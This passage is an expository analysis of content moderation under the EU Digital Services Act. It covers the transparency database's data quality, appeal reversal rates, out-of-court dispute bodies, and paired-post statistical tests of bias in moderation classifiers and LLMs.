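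An appellant might most want to rely on the fields on automation, but they are among the least reliable. In the database, X marks nearly all its decisions as not automated, yet it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination implausible. Pinterest describes 99% of its decisions as partially automated, but in its report it claims very high levels of full automation. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although both report heavy use of automation.

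If Facebook had removed the woman's post, the last row of her entry would therefore probably read "partially", even if no person had looked at the post. This would count against her under the GDPR, which gives a right to contest only fully automated decisions. She cannot check the label herself, but a court can examine how the decision was made, as the one in Amsterdam did with X. The Commission's figure of 43% fully automated decisions has the same problem because it adds up what platforms enter.

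The accuracy figures in the reports are also hard to use. Facebook reports a precision of 0.96 for its automated systems, which would mean that about 4% of what they flag breaks no rule, but Meta itself estimates that one removal in ten is a mistake. The two figures may cover different decisions, and neither gives the error rate for posts that quote a slur. YouTube reports that its systems catch 99.96% of violations in advertisements and 0.15% in users' own content. The second figure is so low that YouTube must be measuring something else or have made a mistake.

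Even the direction of the gap can change. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025), an earlier comparison, found that Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million terminated accounts and the database 12.6 million, while the fourth report listed 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. The paper also cites Instagram's own risk assessment, according to which the company generates some database entries afterwards from logs instead of taking them directly from its moderation process. Such entries would be a poor basis for a faithful explanation, because a log may record the outcome and category of a decision without recording what led to them.

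### What has changed since 2023

The database opened in September 2023, and three studies describe its first months. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that the same eight platforms submitted up to January 2024. The platforms labelled the vast majority of the decisions as automated, and 99% of decisions applied uniformly across the EU and its associated countries. The field for the content's language was optional then and still is. Nobody can therefore use the database to check whether software removes quoted slurs more often in Estonian than in English, although such mistakes are likely in languages where a model had little training text.

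In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues compared the form with the legal requirements and examined 131 million statements. They estimated that over 99.8% cited the platform's terms rather than a law. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, covered 353 million statements and found that platforms seldom filled in the optional fields that would have made their reasons more specific. It also found that X reported no use of automation in the database but described using it in its own reports. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found many of the same faults a year later.

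Since then the Commission has standardised the transparency reports and, on 1 July 2025, changed the form to match them. The new form has categories for cyber violence and consumer information, and "Scope of platform service" has become the catch-all about the provider's terms. The keyword "Hate speech" is now "Illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics". The new labels are closer to legal language, but this one no longer fits a lawful post that a platform removes under its own rule on slurs. The standard format let Trujillo and colleagues compare reports and entries automatically, which is how they found so many mismatches. The form still has no field for what in a post led to the decision.

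The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises a meeting on 2 December 2026 between the Commission, the large platforms, search engines and national regulators. They discussed problems with category labels and data quality, and inconsistencies between the database and the reports. The participants promised to cooperate on more accurate data, but the summary lists no decisions or new fields.

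Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to make more fields mandatory, define full and partial automation, and check reports with software before publication. Ranucci and colleagues would add a mandatory field for the kind of rule the platform enforced. Neither proposal would require the passage at issue or a score. Platforms might fill a compulsory text field for the passage with stock phrases, as they have the existing ones. That would be harder if the form required two numbers, the score and the threshold. Without the post, a reader could not tell from these numbers whether a removal was right, but a regulator could count the removals with scores close to the threshold, such as 0.81 against 0.80, and ask to see those first. The threshold would have to stay out of the public copy because it would help people who want to remain just below it.

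## How often appeals succeed, and what that shows

A database entry doesn't show whether a removal was right. An appeal gives better evidence, because a person or system reviews the post again and platforms have to report how often they reverse themselves. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That 30% depends on who appeals and what they are able to send, so it is neither the platforms' error rate nor proof that users can defend themselves well.

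### Appeals inside the platforms

The largest platforms reported on the second half of 2025 in a common format for the first time. Maynard added up their figures in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million (39.1%) of the original decisions. Without TikTok, the largest of them, the share is 35.5%.

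| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Facebook and Instagram, with about 15 million complaints between them, fall between 30% and 40%.

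Marketplaces reverse their decisions most often. Maynard thinks they restore many contested product listings on a second look. But some sellers may have corrected the listing or sent a missing certificate first. In those cases the original decision was right, and the platform is counting recourse as a reversal.

YouTube reverses its decisions least often and suspends the most appellants, with 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints. It may receive an unusual number of hopeless appeals or be unusually strict, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

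Maynard's totals also don't separate appeals against automated decisions from appeals against human ones. Software now makes about half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. If half of the appeals concerned such decisions, an overall reversal rate of 39% could mean that platforms reversed 60% of the appealed automated decisions and 18% of the appealed human ones, or the reverse.

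### Decisions by outside bodies

Few users go on to out-of-court bodies, which received 14,989 disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. These bodies side with users more often than not. In the first half of 2025, the Commission counted over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In the second half, by Maynard's count, 6,641 of 7,770 decisions (85.5%) went against the platform.

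The jump from 52% to 85.5% over the summer probably happened because more platforms lost without a review, not because moderation got much worse. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, asks the platform for the disputed post. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. Defaults made up 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72%, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). It overturned 59% of the 2,907 platform decisions it could examine. Counting the defaults as overturned raises the figure to 88%.

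The Berlin body User Rights has the same problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in 66% of the cases where it needed to see restricted content, it had to decide with information missing, and it decided nearly all of those for the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it rejected 72.1% of the platforms' assessments. The article's contributors all work for either User Rights or Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have a stake in the system's success.

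Even the 59% from Appeals Centre Europe comes mostly from disputes in which people or organisations wanted somebody else's post taken down. These made up about three quarters of the cases it reviewed, and it sided with the complainants in 63% of them. For posts that a platform had removed, it sided with the complainants in 52% of nearly 600 cases. It overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech, the category that would cover the bus stop post. That rate would put the woman's chances slightly below half, though 77 cases from several platforms and languages are weak evidence about quoted slurs.

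Appeals Centre Europe made nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content. It saw the content in about 590 of these cases and overturned 306 of those removals. It decided the rest by default, without seeing the content, so the platforms' overall error rate is very uncertain. That rate would be about 17% if every removal decided by default was correct, and about 84% if every one was a mistake.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

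Suppose a platform makes 1,000 moderation decisions and 50 of them are wrong. Of the 50 people affected by the wrong decisions, 30 appeal. Of the 950 people whose posts broke the rules, 70 appeal. A reviewer who never makes a mistake reverses 30 of the 100 appealed decisions. The reversal rate is 30%, the same as in the Commission's count, but the platform's error rate is 5%.

In general, let $e$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrong decisions that users appeal, and $a_r$ the share of right decisions that users appeal. With perfect review,

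$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

In the example, $e = 0.05$, $a_w = 30/50 = 0.6$ and $a_r = 70/950 \approx 0.074$. The reversal rate would equal the error rate only if people appealed right and wrong decisions at the same rate. We expect people with a good case to appeal more often, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate.

Meta's numbers fit this. The company estimates that about one in ten of the items it removes broke no rule, while Facebook and Instagram reverse 30% to 40% of appealed decisions. If the reversal rate is 35% and review is again assumed to be perfect, the formula implies that people with wrongful removals are about five times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones.

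Without an outside estimate of this kind, the reversal rate barely narrows the range of possible error rates. In the example, the reviewer checked 100 of the 1,000 decisions and found 30 wrong. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if the other 900 decisions were all correct, to 93%, if they were all wrong. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out would take a random sample of the 900, because the appeals data alone can't.

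Reviewers also make mistakes, and these can offset each other in the reversal rate. If a reviewer catches 24 of the 30 wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses seven of the 70 right ones, the reversal rate is 31%. That is close to the 30% that perfect review would produce, yet the reviewer got 13 of 100 cases wrong. The most worrying errors are those the reviewer shares with the first decision-maker. If both the classifier and the reviewer treat every quoted slur as an insult, people who quote slurs to recount abuse lose their appeals, and the low reversal rate makes the classifier look accurate.

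TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, according to Trujillo and colleagues, which implies that about 2.4% of flagged items are harmless. But TikTok's 7.1 million reversals equal about 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative to enforce its terms. Successful appeals therefore already exceed the errors that the precision figure allows for, without counting users who never appealed. The two figures are hard to reconcile, although the comparison is loose because some complaints come from people who reported a post that TikTok left up, and because people as well as software took the actions.

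Reversal rates match errors even less well when compared across platforms. YouTube's rate would make it the most accurate of the large social platforms, but it reported a precision of 86% for the software that moderates users' content, the lowest figure any of them reported. YouTube's accuracy figures are odd in other ways too, so this is better evidence against comparing platforms by their reversal rates than against YouTube.

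The cost of appealing also changes the success rate, because it changes who appeals. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the DSA's first draft. In a game that imitated content moderation, users could pay a non-negligible fee to take disputes to an outside body whose decisions bound the platform. The platform refunded the fee and paid the body only if the user won. Under these rules, the platforms' own decisions became more accurate.

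The final law made the outside decisions non-binding and the fee optional. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges loses business to one that doesn't. None of the eleven certified bodies now charges users, and the Hungarian body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity. They work with a partnership of platforms, which have reason to want fewer disputes because platforms pay for each one, win or lose. Whether or not they are right, a fee would affect the reversal rate by changing who appeals, much as the questions for banned Reddit users did. If it deterred 50 of the 70 people with bad cases and five of the 30 with good ones, the reversal rate in the example would rise from 30% to 56%, although the platform would be no less accurate.

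### Whether an explanation led to the reversal

The published totals don't include what each appellant was told, so we can't learn from them whether better explanations help appeals succeed. There may also be little variation to compare, because platforms send so many people the same stock phrases.

One large piece of evidence suggests that appeals succeed for reasons other than explanations. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of its duty to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Yet the two platforms reversed more than five million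 of their decisions after complaints in that same half-year.

If the Commission was right about the form, those users won because a second review reached a different result, not because of anything they argued. Even a perfect explanation could have influenced only whether they clicked to appeal. Anyone who proposes counterfactual explanations to help appellants has to show that they improve on this baseline, in which a click with no argument succeeds about a third of the time.

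A second look with no new information is best at catching mistakes that are obvious from the post, such as software taking a photo of a sand dune for nudity. It is worse at catching mistakes that depend on something the reviewer doesn't know or notice, so the woman at the bus stop could be among the two thirds who click to appeal and lose.

Better explanations might even lower the reversal rate while helping more people recover their posts. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, if clearer notices led 45 of the 50 people with good cases to appeal instead of 30, and 155 people with bad cases to appeal instead of 70, a perfect reviewer would reverse 45 of 200 decisions. The reversal rate would fall from 30% to 22.5%, but 15 more people would have their posts back.

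Cases before the out-of-court bodies are slightly more informative because the platform receives the user's own explanation. The body passes it on at the start of a case, and the platform can reverse its decision before anyone rules on it. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed ended this way. At CEAH, another of the bodies, 16 of 165 concluded cases did.

Perhaps the users' explanations persuaded the platforms. A person may also have been reading the post for the first time, or the platform may have preferred to give in rather than argue. The variation between platforms makes the last two explanations more likely. More than half of the cases ended early at one platform, compared with about 2% at another. The quality of users' explanations presumably doesn't vary that much between platforms, so most of the difference must come from how the platforms handle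 disputes or from the kinds of cases they get.

Germany's digital regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that most of the complaints it received in 2025 concerned either inadequate reasons for platforms' decisions or difficulty reporting illegal content. It opened 26 proceedings against services in its own jurisdiction, with statements of reasons and internal complaints among the main subjects. This is evidence that people find current notices poor, but not that better notices would have got their posts restored.

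### A text box and three files

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. Facebook and Instagram will let users explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files. Meta has four months to do this, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, so users should have the new form by the end of March 2027. Other commitments concern reporting illegal posts, including a reporting tool that users can reach in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

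The woman at the bus stop can write in the text box that she was repeating what a man had shouted at her, which is the overruling evidence her appeal needs.

Attaching files will help in other cases. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports the Commission's example of a user who needs to prove that a Facebook page belongs to her. An essayist could attach the source of a quotation, and someone whose video the software transcribed incorrectly could attach a correct transcript.

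The new form also makes explanations more useful, because a user who can send evidence needs to know what to prove. Suppose a photographer learns that his picture matched a file on the platform's list of banned images. He can now use the three attachments to send the original file and the rest of the series from the shoot, whereas he could do nothing with the explanation when he had only a button.

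How useful the form is depends on who reads it. Ströbele Romero doubts that a text field and attachments will be enough where Meta has wrongly suspended accounts, since Meta apparently automates its handling of complaints as well as its moderation. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The DSA does not specify how closely a person must read the attachments.

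The Commission has not declared Meta compliant. It told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case isn't a finding of compliance and that it could open new proceedings. No proceedings concerning Meta's moderation or its complaint system are currently open.

The switch to the new form could be a rare chance to measure how much users' explanations help their appeals. Meta could give the text box to a random half of its EU users first and compare how many posts are restored in each half, but it has announced no such plan. Comparing the months before and after the switch would be less reliable because Meta is moving to LLM moderation at the same time, which changes the decisions that people appeal and perhaps the reviews. Even the randomised comparison would test only the effect of what users tell the platform.

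### What a dispute body gets to see

An outside reviewer who has the post could avoid many of these problems. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, concludes that the system is working and developing, and that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical connections and cooperation in good faith. Outside consultants carried out the study using legal analysis and consultations with dispute bodies, platforms and national regulators. They did not assess whether any platform complies with the law.

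The study identifies five problem areas: which decisions the bodies may review, how platforms and bodies exchange information about cases, how platforms tell users about the bodies, fees, and whether platforms carry out the decisions. The exchange of information matters most for counterfactuals, because nobody can test how a classifier treats an altered version of a post without having the original.

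The bodies' own reports show that this exchange works badly, and worst for account suspensions. In those disputes, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the item, even though the user had given all the agreed details. Sometimes they sent the short biography from the user's profile, which is of little use for judging a post.

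Not all of this looks like obstruction. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems, so even a willing employee may not find the file. Hungary's dispute body received cases from the platform it dealt with most through a special interface, which had technical faults throughout 2025. The Austrian body RTR reported that a complicated sign-up process with platforms hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. CEAH complained of brief, standardised or abstract submissions.

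A user who wins by default often gains nothing, because the decisions don't bind the platform. Eder and colleagues measured the share of complainants at User Rights who finally got what they wanted, either through an early reversal or because the platform carried out the decision. It was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% across Meta's platforms. A user who wins against Meta by default is therefore unlikely to see her post again, but her case still counts as a success in the reversal rate.

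Eder and colleagues recommend standard technical links between platforms and dispute bodies. These links could also let independent reviewers run altered versions of a post through the classifier, but the current system can't reliably deliver even the original post, so it is a long way from giving reviewers access to the model.

The Commission may take this up. It held a workshop on out-of-court settlement with the largest platforms and national regulators on 20 October 2026. On 4 December it asked the public for evidence to use in its evaluation of the whole DSA, which will cover internal complaints and out-of-court settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

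### A photograph from Czechia

In December 2025 a Czech-based photographer who takes artistic nudes asked Appeals Centre Europe to review Facebook's removal of a nude photo. The nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. In this case Meta sent the reviewers the picture. They compared it with the published policy, found that the removal was wrong and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so about three months later, in March 2026.

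The Centre doesn't say whether software removed the photo. If it did, the most likely counterfactual explanation is that the photo would have stayed up if the person had been dressed, which the photographer already knew. The removal was reversed because reviewers could see that the photo met a condition in the rule. The photographer didn't need to know anything about a classifier for them to see this.

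A simple counterfactual, which looks for the smallest edit that would change the decision, would also have missed the right outcome in this case, an age limit. An explanation of the form "without X, your photo would have stayed up" treats the decision as a choice between leaving the photo up and removing it. A reader of Meta's policy would find that an age limit was a third option.

A dispute from Romania is closer to the case of the bus stop post. TikTok suspended an account for hate speech, and the user complained in March 2025. Appeals Centre Europe received the item behind the suspension in May and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the recommendation to restore the item and delete the violation from the account's record. Like Danny Mekić, the user may not have known which post led to the penalty, and identifying it would have been enough explanation.

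In the Netherlands, TikTok suspended another user over content that praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment. The reviewers agreed with TikTok that the content promoted or incited violence. TikTok would presumably have left the account alone without that content, so a counterfactual explanation would have been true and easy to understand, but it would not have helped the user.

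## Tests with altered posts as evidence for regulators

A dispute body rules on one post, so the man whose post would have stayed up with "straight" in place of "gay" has good grounds for an appeal. A regulator has to establish that the platform has broken the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain their decisions, review complaints and reduce the risks their systems create, but doesn't require every moderation decision to be right. For a regulator, the man's counterfactual is one observation about a system that makes millions of decisions, and the same change might have the opposite effect on another post.

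Many such observations can support a case, but only if the method of collecting them would also reveal decisions that contradict it.

### The routes to a regulator

The man can complain under Article 53 to the Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises platforms in his country. An organisation can also complain for him, as GFF did for Patrick Kelleher. The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, so a wrong removal is not enough by itself. The coordinator assesses the complaint and can pass it on to the country where the platform has its main EU establishment, which for Facebook is Ireland.

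Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties concerning systemic risk, and only the Commission enforces those. A coordinator can ask the Commission to investigate such a platform, but under Article 65 the request must include facts showing that the suspected breach is "of a systemic nature". One counterfactual could hardly do that. The European Parliament and Council gave regulators and others these means of finding more:

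| Article | What it provides | Possible use in a case about biased moderation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The platform assesses its systemic risks every year, including risks to free expression and non-discrimination | Check whether it looked for the bias |
| 35 | The platform takes reasonable and effective measures against those risks | Check whether it reduced the bias |
| 37 | Independent auditors examine compliance every year at the platform's expense | Have them run the test |
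| 40 | Regulators obtain data and explanations of how algorithms work and how the platform tested them; approved researchers obtain data | Ask for the platform's own test results |
| 69 | Commission inspectors can demand access to algorithms and question staff on the premises | Run the test on site |
| 72 | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms and the preservation of documents | Keep the model version and its records |

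Article 34 requires platforms to consider their moderation systems and any regional or linguistic aspects of a risk. A large platform therefore ought to check whether its model treats one dialect more harshly than another. If it didn't check, or found the problem and did too little, a regulator could have a case without proving that any particular removal was wrong. The European Parliament and Council set a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

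None of these articles mentions altered posts. An order for access to an algorithm could plausibly include running test posts through it, though no court appears to have ruled on this. Recital 96, in the DSA's preamble, gives this reading some support because it lists data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of moderation algorithms as something regulators may require.

### Five hundred pairs

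In a paired-post test, an investigator writes each post in two versions that differ in one attribute, submits both and compares the decisions. For example, she might write 500 harmless posts about everyday life in which the author mentions being gay in one version and being straight in the other.

| | Platform removes B | Platform keeps B |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform removes A** | 15 pairs | 60 pairs |
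| **Platform keeps A** | 20 pairs | 405 pairs |

The platform removes 15% of the A versions and 7% of the B versions. To see whether chance could explain the gap, we can ignore the 420 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If the word made no difference, each of the other 80 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, and we would expect about 40 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

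$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 20 or more roughly once in 100,000. The removal rates differ by eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about five to 11.

By the same arithmetic, a single counterfactual proves little, because a pair whose outcomes differ must differ in one direction or the other. If five pairs differ, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in 16. At least six differing pairs are needed for significance at the usual 5% level. For a three-to-one split like the one above, about 180 pairs would give the investigator an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a small test for a regulator.

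A regulator can't get the same evidence by adding up users' counterfactual explanations. Suppose 60 gay users each complain that their post would have stayed up if it had said "straight". All 60 pairs will show the platform removing only the "gay" version, because platforms send these notices only to people whose posts they removed, and the software searches for edits that reverse the decision. The group can't include anyone who wrote one of the 20 posts that the platform would remove only in the "straight" version. If the true split were 40 to 40, all 40 gay complainants would still have counterfactuals showing removal of only the "gay" version. Complaints can help an investigator choose which attribute to test, but the test itself needs new pairs.

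### What a lopsided result leaves open

McNemar's test shows that the edit affected the decisions, but it doesn't check whether the edit changed only the intended attribute. That assumption is usually the weakest point. "I'm straight and I love this bar" is odder than the same sentence with "gay", so the classifier may be reacting partly to the oddness. The problem is worse with dialect, because a rewrite can also change how angry, formal or friendly the post sounds.

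The investigator can reduce this doubt by asking speakers of the dialect who don't know the classifier's decisions whether the two versions mean the same thing, and dropping the pairs that don't. She can also run a control with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the name of the bar, to see how often the classifier reacts to any edit at all.

The pairs must also be independent. If she makes 500 pairs by putting 50 different place names into ten sentences, she has tested only ten sentences, and the figure of one in 100,000 is far too small. Random variation between runs matters less because it adds pairs of both kinds equally, which makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create one.

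Even a perfect set of pairs doesn't establish which version the platform decided wrongly. In this example, we know the removals were wrong because the investigator wrote only harmless posts. If the posts were insults, as in the earlier case of the two religions, the platform could treat both versions equally by removing both. A test of a classifier also doesn't cover what happens after the classifier's decision. If human reviewers catch most of the 60 wrong removals, users suffer less than the scores suggest.

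### Outside tests of moderation software

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found a correlation between African American English and hate-speech labels across different people's posts. Later researchers have swapped words or dialects while keeping the content the same.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services that websites can use to score text, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw unit. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. For the paired part, they chose 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. Swapping these terms gave them 25,738 sentence pairs from artificial templates and 9,190 from real posts. Their measure for each pair is

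$$\text{gap} = f(\text{dominant term}) - f(\text{marginalised term})$$

where $f$ is the service's hate score. A negative gap means that the sentence about the marginalised group scored higher.

Sentences with terms for most minority groups scored higher, though for some groups the difference was small, and sentences with Latino terms often scored lower than the same sentences with "white". Of the five services, Amazon's had the strongest bias, which was against terms for Muslims and Jews. The bias against LGBTQ+ terms appeared on every service and in every sample. Words meaning gay raised the score by an average of 0.24 over the comparison term. With that increase, a post that scored 0.60 with the comparison term would score 0.84, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.80. But the website that uses the service sets the threshold, so the scores don't measure how many posts any platform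 removed.

The swap test also separated errors triggered by a group's name from errors triggered by other words, which ordinary error rates combine. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless statements about Muslims, yet swapping the word "Muslim" made no large difference. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" were responsible. A regulator with only the swap test might therefore have cleared the service, while the error rate alone would have shown only that something was wrong.

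These services have since changed, and platforms are moving to LLMs. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports tests of 19 LLMs from nine organisations, run between January and March 2026. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages, each in a Standard American English version and an African American English version with the same content, and asked each model 50 times whether each version was toxic. Eighteen of the 19 models called the African American English version toxic more often, by nine percentage points on average. All 19 were more likely to call that version angry.

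Törnberg tested only 20 pairs of messages, and he rightly counted each pair as one observation however many times he repeated the question. He produced the dialect versions by applying a list of documented grammatical features, so they may not quite match how anyone really writes. The 19 models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

His other experiment shows that the result of a test can depend on which attribute it changes. When he kept the dialect the same and changed only the person's name, the differences mostly shrank, and on hireability they reversed. Every model rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, but rated writers of African American English as much less hireable. Developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for. A platform could therefore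 pass a test that swaps names and fail one that swaps dialects, and if a regulator let the platform choose, it would probably submit the name test.

Wang and Song measured a different kind of failure in September 2026, hateful posts that a model leaves up. For each sentence template $t$ and group $g$, let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if the model judged the sentence wrongly and 0 if not. With seven groups, the excess error for a group is

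$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big)$$

A template adds nothing to the excess if the model misjudges it for every group, and adds 1 before averaging if the model misjudges it only for women. For hateful statements about women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Both models agree closely with human labels overall, so a platform could report high accuracy and still have this problem. Nobody receives a removal notice for these posts, so the people who wrote them have nothing to appeal. People who report such posts can complain, but each sees only one decision.

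The pairing also showed that one disparity had been overstated. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only statements that existed for all seven groups, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Most of GLM's mistakes involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the test suite includes sentences with reclaimed slurs only for some groups.

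This doesn't make the mistakes harmless. Some groups have no equivalent of a reclaimed slur, so a paired test has to leave out posts that contain one, along with the people affected. To assess these posts, an investigator needs judgments from people who know how the word is used. *Policy Over Purpose* collects such judgments for 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have matched the majority label for 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and only after receiving explicit definitions. WildGuard, a safety model built for chatbot conversations rather than social media, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

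In the same audit, ShieldGemma, Google's safety model, was given an extra instruction saying that reclaimed slurs are allowed. This lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. Its results improved mainly because it had been flagging too much content overall. After a platform announces a fix, a regulator should repeat the test with hateful posts as well as harmless ones, or it may reward the platform for moderating less.

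### From test sentences to a live platform

All these researchers tested models through interfaces that anyone can use. Posting the pairs on a real platform would be closer to what users experience, but it is difficult to do well. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), a study of recommendations rather than removals, reports that TikTok banned five of its automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In some countries, including Italy, the bans came so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit at all. They suspect this was partly because faulty proxy servers made accounts appear to be in the wrong country.

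Testing removals is also difficult because each removal counts against the account. The platform may then treat later posts from that account more strictly, so the second version of a pair would not get the same treatment as the first. The investigator would need to use many accounts and post the versions in random order. Hateful test posts would also expose real users to abuse.

The Commission could avoid most of this by running the pairs on the platform's own system without publishing them. Inspectors would get the scores as well as the decisions, and could ask for the model's instructions and threshold. They would still need to confirm that they were testing the model in actual use, for example by mixing in real posts whose scores the platform recorded when it removed them and checking that the scores match.

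Researchers approved under Article 40 have a weaker position, because the article gives them access to data but doesn't mention running the model. Records of past decisions are a poor substitute for running it, since two users seldom write posts that differ by only one word. The platform can also ask to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

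### What regulators and auditors have done so far

No regulator appears to have published a test with altered posts or based a DSA decision on one. The Commission has opened cases about failures of whole systems. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) lists proceedings against X over the spread of illegal content, against TikTok over election risks, and against the marketplace Temu over illegal products and addictive design, among other things. The case that led to Meta's new complaint form also concerned a design that affected every user.

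The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaches concerning advertising records and researchers' access to public data. As part of the remedy, X must undergo an independent audit and carry out its recommendations in full, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national coordinators had judged X's audit plans insufficient, and the Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account. The audit is a useful precedent for outside checks on a remedy, but it will not measure moderation errors. X also agreed to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public data, which will be more useful for studying posts that stayed up than posts that X removed.

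The DSA's yearly audits look more promising in principle. Auditors must assess all the duties in the chapter that contains the rules on statements of reasons and internal complaints, so they can hardly ignore explanations and appeals. But they could confirm that platforms send notices and answer complaints without testing whether the decisions were right.

Published attention has gone mostly to other subjects. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) traces four topics through the 2026 filings of 12 services: the guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. It does not trace explanations, appeals or wrongful removals. Some of this year's reports had not appeared by 1 December, and an individual audit may still cover these subjects. Readers can check with the searchable library that Scott and Jahangir describe,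 but it matches exact words, so a search for "appeal" will miss a report containing only "complaint".

Auditors can be tough when they examine a subject closely. FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub, rejected the site's argument against checking every visitor's age and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor could examine a paired-post test just as closely. It already has a right to the platform's data and premises, and the platform pays for the audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a plan for carrying out the recommendations or to justify not carrying them out.
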